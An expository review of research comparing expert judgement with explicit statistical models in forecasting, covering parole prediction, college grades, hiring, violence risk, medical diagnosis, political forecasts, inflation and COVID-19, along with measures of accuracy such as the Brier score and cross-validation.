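# Expert judgement and explicit statistical models in forecasting: accuracy, openness to inspection, and learning from feedback

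## Two ways of making a forecast, and how they are compared

A parole board predicting whether a prisoner will break parole, or a bank predicting whether a firm will fail, can make the forecast in two ways. One is expert judgement, in which a person who knows the field weighs the evidence in their head and reaches a conclusion. The other is an explicit model, a written procedure that turns stated inputs into a forecast, so anyone who applies it to the same inputs gets the same answer. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, on parole, college grades, medical diagnosis, bankruptcy and much else.

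The older literature calls expert judgement "clinical" prediction, even when the expert is a loan officer or an admissions committee. It calls an explicit model "mechanical", and uses "statistical" or "actuarial" only for a rule derived from the record of past cases. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit that depends on an income threshold, which is a mechanical rule that nobody derived from past frequencies. In either kind of forecast, a cue is a piece of information used to predict, such as a test score or a previous conviction.

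### Collecting and combining

An explicit model still needs people to collect its data. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* set the terms of the debate, distinguished collecting data from combining it, and he compared judgement and formulas only as ways of combining it. An interviewer's impression or a nurse's note can go into a formula as long as someone records it as a number or a category.

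In a study from Meehl's book, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, skilled judges read material from initial interviews and rated each case on several fairly complex factors. A crude formula then combined the ratings to predict "movement", meaning the progress of the case. The formula's index correlated .62 with movement in the cases used to build it and .52 in 47 new ones. With so few new cases, the .52 is a rough figure (anything from about .3 to .7 would be compatible with it), but it is well above zero. The same judges also forecast directly from the interviews whether there would be movement. Those forecasts had no validity, and the three judges did not agree with one another. The judges had evidently picked up what mattered in the interviews but could not combine it into a valid forecast.

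### Burgess's parole table

The earliest comparison that Meehl found grew out of a parole scandal in Illinois. In 1926, inmates escaping from a prison there murdered a deputy warden, and police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles. The governor appointed a commission of experts, and the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess developed a method of parole prediction for its 1928 report (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*).

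Burgess went through the files of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois institutions, and coded each man on 21 factors, among them offence, criminal record, age, work record and nationality. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, sets out the scoring. At Joliet prison 28.4% of the parolees had violated parole. Burgess split each factor into subclasses and gave a man one point if the violation rate in his subclass was below that average, and nothing if it was above. For work record, the rates were 44.4% for men who had never worked, 30.3% for casual work, 24.3% for irregular work and 12.2% for regular work, so men with irregular or regular work got the point and the others did not. Adding up the 21 zeros and ones gave the score. For the 1,000 Joliet men it came out like this:

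| Score | Men who violated parole | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 1 of 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 3 of 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 8 of 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 16 of 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 25 of 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 30 of 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 126 of 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 57 of 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 19 of 25 | 76.0% |

Two prison psychiatrists had sorted prisoners into likely successes, likely violators and doubtful cases. To compare the table with their opinions, one has to choose a score above which the table counts as forecasting success. Published accounts give different hit rates for the same study because they use different cutoffs. Recht uses ten points, while Meehl's figures match a cutoff of seven.

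| Forecaster | Right when forecasting success | Right when forecasting violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess score, line at ten | 86% | 51% |
| Burgess score, line at seven | 76% | 69% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

With the cutoff at ten, the score did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both counts, though one margin was a single point and another comparison was a tie. With the cutoff at seven, it did worse on successes and clearly better on violations. The psychiatrists also had an advantage that the percentages don't reflect, because they could answer "doubtful", while the score gave a forecast for every man. Nobody knows how often they gave that answer. Meehl judged it "quite safe to favor the statistical method". That seems fair about which method did better, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

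### Meehl's question, and Allport's objection

Burgess's study shows why Meehl wanted ground rules. In Recht's reconstruction, Meehl asked whether a statistical rule or an expert makes more accurate forecasts when given a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data. Both must forecast the same outcome for the same cases from the same information. Meehl left open-ended questions to the experts.

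Each condition prevents an unfair advantage. If the cases differ, one side may have had easier ones, and an expert who is allowed to decline to answer can skip the hard ones. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) therefore left out of its survey some comparisons in which only the experts could reserve judgement. The outcome must also be measured carefully. Burgess counted officially recorded violations, so a psychiatrist who correctly predicted a crime that no one detected would have been marked wrong.

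Researchers have often broken the rule that both methods should use the same information, nearly always in the expert's favour, because experts tend to see everything that goes into the formula as well as an interview or an examination. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, pointed out that a win for the formula still counts in such a comparison, since the formula had less information. A win for the expert is harder to interpret, because the expert may be better at combining evidence or may just have had more of it. In the second case, a formula with the extra cues might have done as well.

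Many psychologists of the time rejected the question itself. In a 1942 passage that Meehl quoted, Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. The percentage describes the group, whereas "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial." Someone who knew all the causes at work in a particular case could say, accidents aside, whether that delinquent would offend again.

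The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint from doctors in 1952. He argued that if every patient is unique and past patients are no guide, then the doctor's experience is also worthless, because it too consists of past patients, only fewer of them and less carefully counted. Meehl, as Recht describes his position, conceded more than Hill. He accepted that cases are unique and that an expert may well notice something decisive that no table contains, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home. But once the expert makes a definite forecast, "we can check up on him actuarially" by counting how often forecasts of this sort come true.

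The 80% figure reflects what a forecaster knows from the broken home alone, so Allport was right that it is not a fixed property of the person. An expert who claims to know more is claiming to distinguish the 20 in a hundred who will give up crime from the 80 who will not, and records can support or refute that claim. The drawback of Meehl's answer is that it judges forecasters by their average performance. Recht thinks this nearly settles the contest in advance, since a statistical rule is designed to do well on average.

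### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that come true. It means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs among all similar cases. In Burgess's table, 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so a forecaster who predicted success for every man would have been right 71.5% of the time. The score was right for 72.2% of the men with the line at ten, and for 75.7% with the line at seven. The first psychiatrist's 30% looks even worse against the base rate, because if those prisoners resembled the Joliet men, the ones marked as likely violators broke parole about as often as anybody else. Burgess's table was not unusually weak. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reports that 22 published tables, when checked, made on average only 16% fewer errors than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

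When the forecast or the outcome is a quantity, such as a grade average, studies usually report a correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, so the correlation of .52 from the interview study corresponds to about 27%.

Forecasts stated as probabilities need a measure that distinguishes 60% from 95%. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the first happens, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and the Brier score is about 0.14.

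| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared errors sum to 0.41, which gives a Brier score of 0.137. Forecasting 0.5 for every event would have scored 0.25, and forecasting one third, the base rate of these three events, would have scored 0.222. Most of the forecaster's penalty comes from the one forecast on the wrong side of 0.5, because squaring gives large errors more weight. A confident mistake, such as a forecast of 0.9 for an event that does not happen, adds 0.81 to the sum.

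A good Brier score requires two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating at all. One who gave every Joliet man a 28.5% chance of violating would have been perfectly calibrated but of no use to a parole board, with a Brier score of 0.204. Giving each man the violation rate of his score group instead lowers the Brier score to 0.158, an improvement of more than a fifth. The hit rate does not reflect much of this improvement because it counts the forecasts for a man with 16 points and a man with 10 as the same.

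### Why a model needs new cases

The figure of 0.158 makes the table look more accurate than it would be on new cases, because it was calculated on the same men whose records were used to build the table. If a few parolees from one county happened to do well, the table adds a point for that county, and the score then matches those men's outcomes partly by chance. Cross-validation, which means testing a model on cases that were not used to fit it, removes this bias. The drop from .62 to .52 in the interview study is a typical result.

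How much this weakens Burgess's result is debatable. Grove and Meehl thought the problem negligible, because the sample was large, the list of factors was fixed beforehand and Burgess did not tune any weights. They also write that expert opinion determined which factors counted as favourable, but Vold and Schuessler write that the violation rates in the files determined which subclasses earned a point. If Vold and Schuessler are right, the hit rates must be somewhat too high, though probably not by much, because the sample had 1,000 men and the weights were equal.

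Vold, unlike Burgess, took the precaution of dividing his cases at random. He split 1,192 Minnesota parolees into an "operating" group of 597 and a control group of 595, and found that men with the same score violated at somewhat different rates in the two groups, as chance alone would produce. But splitting one batch of cases guards only against chance, and conditions can change between batches. Schuessler describes how this happened to later tables. One researcher built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and tested it on 2,838 released in the next six months. In the second group, violation rates no longer changed steadily from low scores to high. In Illinois, parolees of 1939 and 1940 violated less often at every score level than a table published in 1938 implied. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin then devised a way to correct the Illinois table each year,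 using the men who had just finished their first twelve months on parole.

Experts and explicit models can be compared on three questions. The first, which most of the literature addresses, is which forecasts more accurately. The second is which of them other people can inspect and dispute. Because Burgess had written down the categories of his factor "social type", Vold could object that they overlapped, since the same man might be a hobo, a drunkard and a gangster. The psychiatrists' percentages can't be examined in this way. The third is which improves once the outcomes are known. Ohlin's yearly correction is one way to improve a model. It is much harder to tell whether a psychiatrist who sees some parolees return to prison gets any better at forecasting.

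## What the studies of individual cases found

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of a formula that used only two cues, a student's score on a college aptitude test and their high-school record. The counsellors knew both cues and, according to Grove and Meehl, also had notes from a preliminary interview, further aptitude and achievement tests, a vocational-interest questionnaire, four personality scales, and an eight-page form on which the student had described siblings, hobbies, the books at home and whether there was a quiet place to study. Each counsellor then interviewed the student before classes began.

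Even with their interviews and questionnaires, the counsellors predicted grades no better than the formula did from two numbers on file. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues tabulated Sarbin's results in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). Among 89 students, the correlation with actual grades was .70 for the formula and .69 for the counsellors. Among another 73, it was .45 for the formula and .35 for the counsellors. The 73 must be the men, because Grove and Meehl report a near tie for women, while for men the formula explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades (.45² minus .35² is .08). With only 73 people, the .10 lead is uncertain.

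Two years earlier, a researcher named Wittman had tested psychiatrists who were predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman's scale had 30 items, rated from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination. They ranged from how long the psychosis had lasted to whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". Wittman chose the weights by judgement, from the importance that previous studies had given each item, so the scale had not been tuned to these patients. The hospital's psychiatrists gave their prognoses at a conference before treatment. Grove and Meehl took these hit rates from Wittman's graph:

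| Outcome of treatment | Psychiatrists right | Scale right | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Over all 343 patients, the scale's predictions were right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists' about 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for everyone would have been right 41% of the time. The therapy staff also judged the outcomes, at a meeting after treatment, and if they remembered the earlier prognoses, this should have raised the psychiatrists' measured accuracy. The gap is far wider than the average in later reviews, so it's a poor guide to how much a formula usually improves accuracy. The study does show that a formula can work with vague, impressionistic cues.

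By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula equalled or beat the experts in all but one, which Meehl scored for the clinicians. A year later Quinn McNemar pointed out that the statistics in that study were inflated, which made it a tie. In 1966 Jack Sawyer reviewed a larger set of studies and sorted them by how researchers had collected the data and how they had combined them. According to Kuncel and colleagues, the reviews from Sawyer's onwards show that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

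### The meta-analysis of 136 studies

These early reviews mostly counted how often each method won. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) was a meta-analysis, which puts the results of many studies on one scale and pools them. Grove and Meehl had described the method and a preliminary count four years earlier. The team looked for studies published in English since the 1920s in which at least one person and at least one mechanical procedure had predicted human behaviour or something related to health. They included the bankruptcy of firms as a kind of collective behaviour but excluded weather, market prices and other non-human outcomes, so the results are not direct evidence about forecasting those.

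Following Meehl, the team required the expert and the formula to judge the same cases from the same information, except that the expert could have additional data. The expert had more data in most of the studies, and the formula had more in none. The team also dropped studies that reported only that the difference was not significant, without giving accuracies, which must have removed some ties. This left 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The judges ranged from people without a degree to medical subspecialists, and the formulas ranged from a cutoff on one cue to early pattern-recognition software.

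Some studies reported hit rates and others correlations, so the team transformed both onto a common scale (an arcsine transformation for hit rates, Fisher's z for correlations) and subtracted the expert's figure from the model's. Where a study contained several comparisons, they took the median. They counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a clear win, which corresponds to a hit rate of 60% against 50%, or a correlation of .57 against .50. The required gap in hit rates is smaller towards the extremes, so a model would need about 87% against an expert who is right 80% of the time.

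By this standard the model clearly won in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinician clearly won in eight (the preliminary count was 64, 64 and eight). On average the mechanical forecasts were about 10% more accurate. If the two methods were equally good, a split of 63 to eight would practically never happen by chance. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found that the model substantially outperformed the clinician in 33% to 47% of studies, and the clinician substantially outperformed the model in 6% to 16%. The count of 63 to eight is at the end of each range that is more favourable to the model. At the other end, the model's clear wins would outnumber the clinician's by only about two to one.

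Training and experience made no significant difference, and experienced clinicians trailed the formulas about as much as novices did. Extra data did not help the clinicians on average, and they fell further behind when the cues included a clinical interview. The kind of formula mattered somewhat. Weighted linear formulas did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well. Formulas that let one cue change the meaning of another, as clinicians often say they do, gained only about two points of hit rate, excluding a single very large study.

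The eight exceptions had no field or type of clinician in common. In seven of them, the clinician had more data than the formula. Grove and Meehl attribute the eight to this advantage and chance, and conclude that research "provides no clear, replicated, robust examples of the informal method's superiority." The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because clinicians had the same advantage in most of the studies they did not win. They concede that the eight could instead be a small minority of situations in which judgement really is better.

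### Whether a tie counts for the model

Almost half the studies ended in a tie, so the overall result depends heavily on how one scores ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit them to the formula because formulas generally cost less. Scored that way, the result is 128 to eight in favour of the formula.

This makes sense for someone who must choose a method and already has the data. A college with test scores and grades on file can apply Sarbin's formula at almost no cost, while every counsellor's forecast requires an interview. The saving is smaller if the formula needs an expert to supply its cues, as Wittman's scale did, or if the expert has to see the person anyway, as a doctor does. But a lower cost doesn't make the model more accurate, so a tie in accuracy favours neither method. Grove's count supports the conclusion that the model was clearly more accurate a little under half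 the time and seldom clearly less accurate.

In many of the studies where experts only matched a formula, the experts had an interview and a thick file, while the formula used just a few of the same cues. The extra information brought the experts little visible benefit, which is evidence against the common belief that it makes their forecasts more accurate.

### Holt's objections

The psychologist Robert Holt, a long-standing critic of Meehl's conclusions, objected that many of the studies were badly designed and set tasks on which formulas were bound to do well. Sarbin's study illustrates the second complaint. It predicted grade averages from two cues, one of which was earlier grades, and a college has plenty of past students from whom to derive the weights. Predicting grades to a decimal place is also not part of a counsellor's job.

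Grove and colleagues excluded studies with certain design flaws, such as those in which experts and formulas judged different people. The most common remaining flaw, unequal information, favoured the clinicians. The researchers also compared studies by task, type of judge, experience and type of data to see whether the result depended on a few convenient tasks. The models' lead was consistent across these comparisons, and was not limited to predicting grades or to psychologists' judgements.

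That is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that the result comes from a few unsuitable tasks, because every study in the set concerns a forecast for which somebody could write a formula and check the outcome. Comparisons of this kind can't include judgements such as a therapist's decision about what a patient's silence means. Comparing the studies with one another also can't expose a weakness that nearly all of them share. A lack of cross-validation, which favours formulas, is common in this literature.

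### Students and job applicants

Kuncel and colleagues addressed this problem in their meta-analysis of hiring and admissions. They collected 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas had used the same or nearly the same information. Where the information differed, the experts had more. The experts also knew the jobs and organisations. For formulas that researchers had fitted to their own samples, Kuncel and colleagues estimated two corrected correlations. The first assumes the best weights for the whole population, which an employer could approach by refining the formula over the years. The second estimates how well the fitted weights would predict outcomes for a new group of applicants.

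| Outcome predicted | Samples | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, new applicants | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grade average | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic achievement | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

For job performance, the ideal formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts', and the formula explains 19% of the variation, compared with 8% for the experts. The team calculates that an employer who hires three in ten applicants and lets experts combine the evidence loses about a quarter of the improvement in the rate of good hires that the selection procedure could have produced. For advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, the formula's lead disappears under the stricter correction.

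Both corrections are estimates, and some of the samples were tiny. In one sample of 35 people, a formula with several cues had a correlation of .78 with job performance, a figure so high that it may reflect overfitting. Five other job-performance samples give a cleaner test because their formulas added or averaged the ratings with equal weights, so there were no fitted weights to inflate the result. The formula led in all five by between .07 and .12, which is less than the headline .16 but harder to attribute to overfitting.

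Experts had a higher correlation than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, a 1964 study of 38 graduate students. Faculty ratings correlated .74 with the students' later achievement, while the formula's predictions correlated .54. The faculty had slightly more information than the formula, and with so few students the result could be due to luck.

### Prisoners and people under psychiatric assessment

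In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues published another large meta-analysis, of studies of mental-health practitioners. It covered 67 studies, and in the most rigorous of them statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. For predictions of violent or criminal behaviour, the advantage was 17%, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

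The evidence that statistical tools predict crime better than people do was for a long time weaker than its reputation. The legal scholar Sonja Starr argued in 2014 that there was "no persuasive evidence" that risk assessment tools predict reoffending better than judges do, since most of the famous comparisons came from other fields. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) examined the nine systematic reviews on the subject. All nine favoured structured assessment, but none had directly compared the tools with unstructured judgement. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had serious flaws. Many had not recorded a forecast and instead treated a decision to release someone as a prediction that the person would not reoffend, though a board may release a prisoner for many other reasons.

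Part of the same team then pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 judgements of risk, in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after the team allowed for the risk of bias. This largely meets Starr's objection that the evidence came from elsewhere.

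In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, untrained people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The participants were told after each of 50 forecasts whether they had been right, feedback that practitioners almost never get. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 without this feedback, risk tools were more accurate than the participants.

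Some tools in this literature are not explicit models. In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates each item on a fixed list of researched risk factors, then decides the overall level of risk without a formula. Palo Alto University cites Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies, and later meta-analyses, in which this method predicted violence about as well as actuarial scoring. These findings fit poorly with the view that experts go wrong mainly in combining the evidence. If they hold up, a good part of the error in unaided judgement may come from which cues people attend to and how consistently they rate them, and a checklist may correct much of it. The figures for individual tools need some caution, because studies by a tool's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did.

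*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* objects that simply calling modern instruments more accurate than practitioners is too optimistic. Clinical predictions of dangerousness were discredited in the 1970s and 1980s because so many of the people whom psychiatrists called dangerous did nothing violent. John Monahan estimated in 1981 that such predictions were right at most one time in three. In a 2012 meta-analysis of modern tools for violent offending by Fazel and colleagues, 41% of the people rated high risk went on to offend violently, so more than half of the high-risk ratings were false alarms. Low-risk ratings were right 91% of the time. Monahan's estimate and the 41% figure come from different populations with different base rates, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

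### Patients

Doctors have done better against formulas than psychologists and parole officers have. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. It included only cross-validated rules, which removes the advantage a formula usually gets from being tested on the data used to build it.

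They also kept two kinds of error apart. A rule can miss people who are ill, and it can fail to clear people who are well, who then go through needless tests. In 41 comparisons the doctor judged without seeing the rule's result, and they came out as follows:

| | Rule cleared more patients | About the same | Rule cleared fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule missed fewer cases | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| About the same | 7 | 16 | 10 |
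| Rule missed more cases | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In seven comparisons, the rule was better on one measure and no worse on the other. The same was true of the doctors in 13 comparisons, and they were better on both measures in one more. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. For example, in a study of 7,940 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung, doctors identified 69% of the clots and a scoring rule identified 68%, and both cleared almost the same share of patients.

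Many differences in the table probably reflect the thresholds that experts and models used for calling a case positive. In another study of suspected lung clots, with 8,138 patients, a rule designed for safety caught 96% of the cases but cleared only 24% of patients, while doctors caught 71% and cleared 67%. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a missed clot does compared with an unnecessary scan. Averaging the two kinds of error into one accuracy figure hides this trade-off.

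In most of the studies, the doctors recorded their findings on a standard form. Sanders and colleagues think this may have improved their diagnoses, much as a checklist seems to help people who assess the risk of violence. But most of the studies had design weaknesses, and the most common one probably favoured the rules.

Doctors most clearly outperformed statistical models in intensive care. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies in which doctors and scoring systems predicted which patients would die, using predictions made within 24 hours of admission. The doctors better distinguished patients who would die from those who would survive. Their diagnostic odds ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08). This ratio divides the odds of a forecast of death among patients who died by the odds among those who survived.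 If a scoring system classified 80% of each group correctly, doctors with that advantage would classify about 85% of each correctly.

That pooled result is hard to reconcile with Grove and Meehl's statement that no replicated example of superior judgement existed, although they wrote that ten years earlier. The result may not mean that doctors combine evidence better. A doctor at the bedside can see things that a scoring system does not record, and a doctor who expects a patient to die may limit treatment, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

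## Experts against models on economies, epidemics and politics

Anyone writing a formula for parole can draw on the files of thousands of prisoners. Someone forecasting next year's inflation or the fall of a government has much less data. There is only one American economy, and a war or a change of policy can make its older records a poor guide. The meta-analysis of 136 studies left out most forecasts of this kind, so its result may not apply to them. It isn't obvious whether the shortage of past cases favours experts or formulas, because both have less to learn from.

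### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years on the best-known test of expert forecasting in politics. He recruited 284 people who made a living "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends", in the words of an account that ayjay (2010) quotes. They included journalists, economists, foreign-policy specialists and intelligence analysts. Tetlock asked them, for example, whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would secede from Canada.

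Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. In an example from Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The experts made forecasts one, three or five years ahead, on questions both inside and outside their own fields.

The account on ayjay's site says the study included 82,361 predictions, while Dan Gardner and Tetlock, writing for Cato Unbound, give about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each of the three outcomes separately, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

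Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal time-series models, called generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, did much better than either the experts or the simple rule. They predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that these models "vastly" outperformed the experts.

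Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists in the original study struggled to do better than people from other fields. The specialists also had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

One reason may be that the forecasters tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, according to CXO Advisory's chapter summary. Suppose one government in ten falls in a given period. A rule that says 10% every time has a Brier score of 0.09, while a forecaster who says 30% every time has a worse score of 0.13. To match the rule, the forecaster would have to be good at telling which governments are in danger.

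The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2007) that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", a reference to Tetlock's image of random guessing as a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock had deliberately avoided "dumb questions", which any expert would get right, so the test left out much of what experts know and a random guesser doesn't. The objection is stronger against the comparison with random guessing than against the comparison with extrapolation, because the extrapolation rule was tested on the same questions and would probably have got many of the easy ones right too. Tetlock and colleagues themselves reject the popular version of the result, that experts do no better than random guessing.

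In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The answers were known by 2022, and the specialists' forecasts had been more accurate than the generalists' on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the difference between the two subjects could easily be a chance result in this group.

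### Forecasts of inflation

Experts have done far better on inflation. *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2007) compared three American surveys with dozens of models. The Survey of Professional Forecasters and the twice-yearly Livingston survey collect forecasts from economists, while the Michigan survey collects them from consumers. Some models projected inflation from its own past. Others were Phillips-curve regressions, which add measures of economic activity such as growth or unemployment, and a third group used interest rates.

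The task was to forecast inflation over the following year. For each method, the team squared the errors, averaged them and took the square root, which gives a typical error in percentage points. They then divided it by the error of a standard time-series model, so a figure below 1 means a more accurate forecast than that model's. For the headline consumer price index, the results were:

| Forecast | From late 1985 to 2002 | From late 1995 to 2002 |
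|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Livingston survey | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Michigan survey of consumers | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Standard time-series model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regime-switching model | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Best Phillips-curve model | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best model with interest rates | 1.09 | 1.01 |

Over the longer period, the standard model's typical error was 1.14 percentage points, compared with just under 0.9 for the professional forecasters. The comparison favoured the models, because Ang and colleagues picked the best Phillips-curve and interest-rate models after seeing the results, and the models of economic activity used revised statistics that nobody had at the time.

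The regime-switching model, which allows inflation to move between more and less persistent phases, narrowly beat all three surveys after 1995. But it was the least accurate method in the table over the longer period, so a forecaster in 1995 would have had little reason to choose it. In every quarter from late 1995 to the end of 2001, the Survey of Professional Forecasters had a better record up to that point than any of the models. (The team left the Livingston survey out of this check because it appears only twice a year.)

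The surveys were less accurate than the standard model on another price index, the deflator for personal consumption, but the participants had not been forecasting that index. A more serious exception is the period before 1985, when the Livingston survey's error was about 5% larger than the standard model's.

The staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have a similarly good record. Before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, they prepare a forecast known for most of its history as the Greenbook. The forecast is a judgement, though the staff consult a large econometric model. *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset* (Faust and Wright, 2019) compares 145 of these forecasts, from 1980 to 2000, with forecasts from ten time-series methods. The methods used the data as they stood on the date of each Greenbook forecast, without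 later revisions.

The staff's typical errors on inflation were 10% to 40% smaller than the models'. The staff also did clearly better on economic growth for the quarter in progress, but for later quarters a model that used only the last four quarters of growth was about as accurate.

Faust and Wright also show how easily a short record can mislead. In 2001, Atkeson and Ohanian concluded from 13 forecasts that the staff predicted inflation no better than a naive rule, which assumed that the past year's inflation would continue. Faust and Wright found that the staff's typical error on those 13 forecasts was 0.96 times that of the naive rule, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 1.28. With the same definitions and the full set of forecasts, the ratio was 0.73.

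*Forecasting Inflation* (Faust and Wright, 2013) makes a broader comparison of old and new methods. Judgement, in the form of surveys of forecasters, again beat the models, often by a wide margin.

Which experts forecast best can change over time. *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (Chudik and Martínez García, 2026) compared 318 Fed staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with the consensus of private forecasters. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the private forecasters. The staff did better in the early years, but the private forecasters generally led from the early 2000s onwards. This suggests that the staff's record from 1980 to 2000 is a poor guide to their later accuracy. It doesn't weaken the case for judgement over models, because both sides were using judgement.

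### Forecasts of epidemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could compare people and models week by week on the same targets. In Germany and Poland, teams of modellers submitted forecasts to a shared hub, which took their median as an ensemble forecast. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) added forecasts from a human crowd in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Between October 2020 and March 2021, participants used a web page to forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They could drag their forecast, and the range around it, on a chart of past numbers.

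The team also submitted the unadjusted output of two simple models. The renewal model estimated how many people each infected person was infecting and held that number constant. The convolution model calculated deaths from reported cases, using the usual delay between the two and the share of cases that end in death.

Bosse and colleagues scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which adds the width of a forecast's ranges to a penalty for outcomes that fall outside them. Lower is better. The table gives the scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the score of an ensemble of the other teams' models:

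| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

The crowd's forecasts were more accurate than the ensemble's for cases but less accurate for deaths, at every range from one to four weeks ahead. But only 32 people took part, most of them dropped out after one submission, and a typical crowd forecast combined six people's answers. The only two people who forecast every week also co-wrote the study.

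The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% ranges for cases contained the actual number 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. It still had the best score for cases because its central forecasts were closer to the actual numbers and it made fewer very large errors.

A follow-up from May to August 2021, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, found a crowd about as accurate as the European ensemble of models on both cases and deaths, though this depended on details of the scoring. The evidence that people forecast cases better than models, and deaths worse, is therefore weak.

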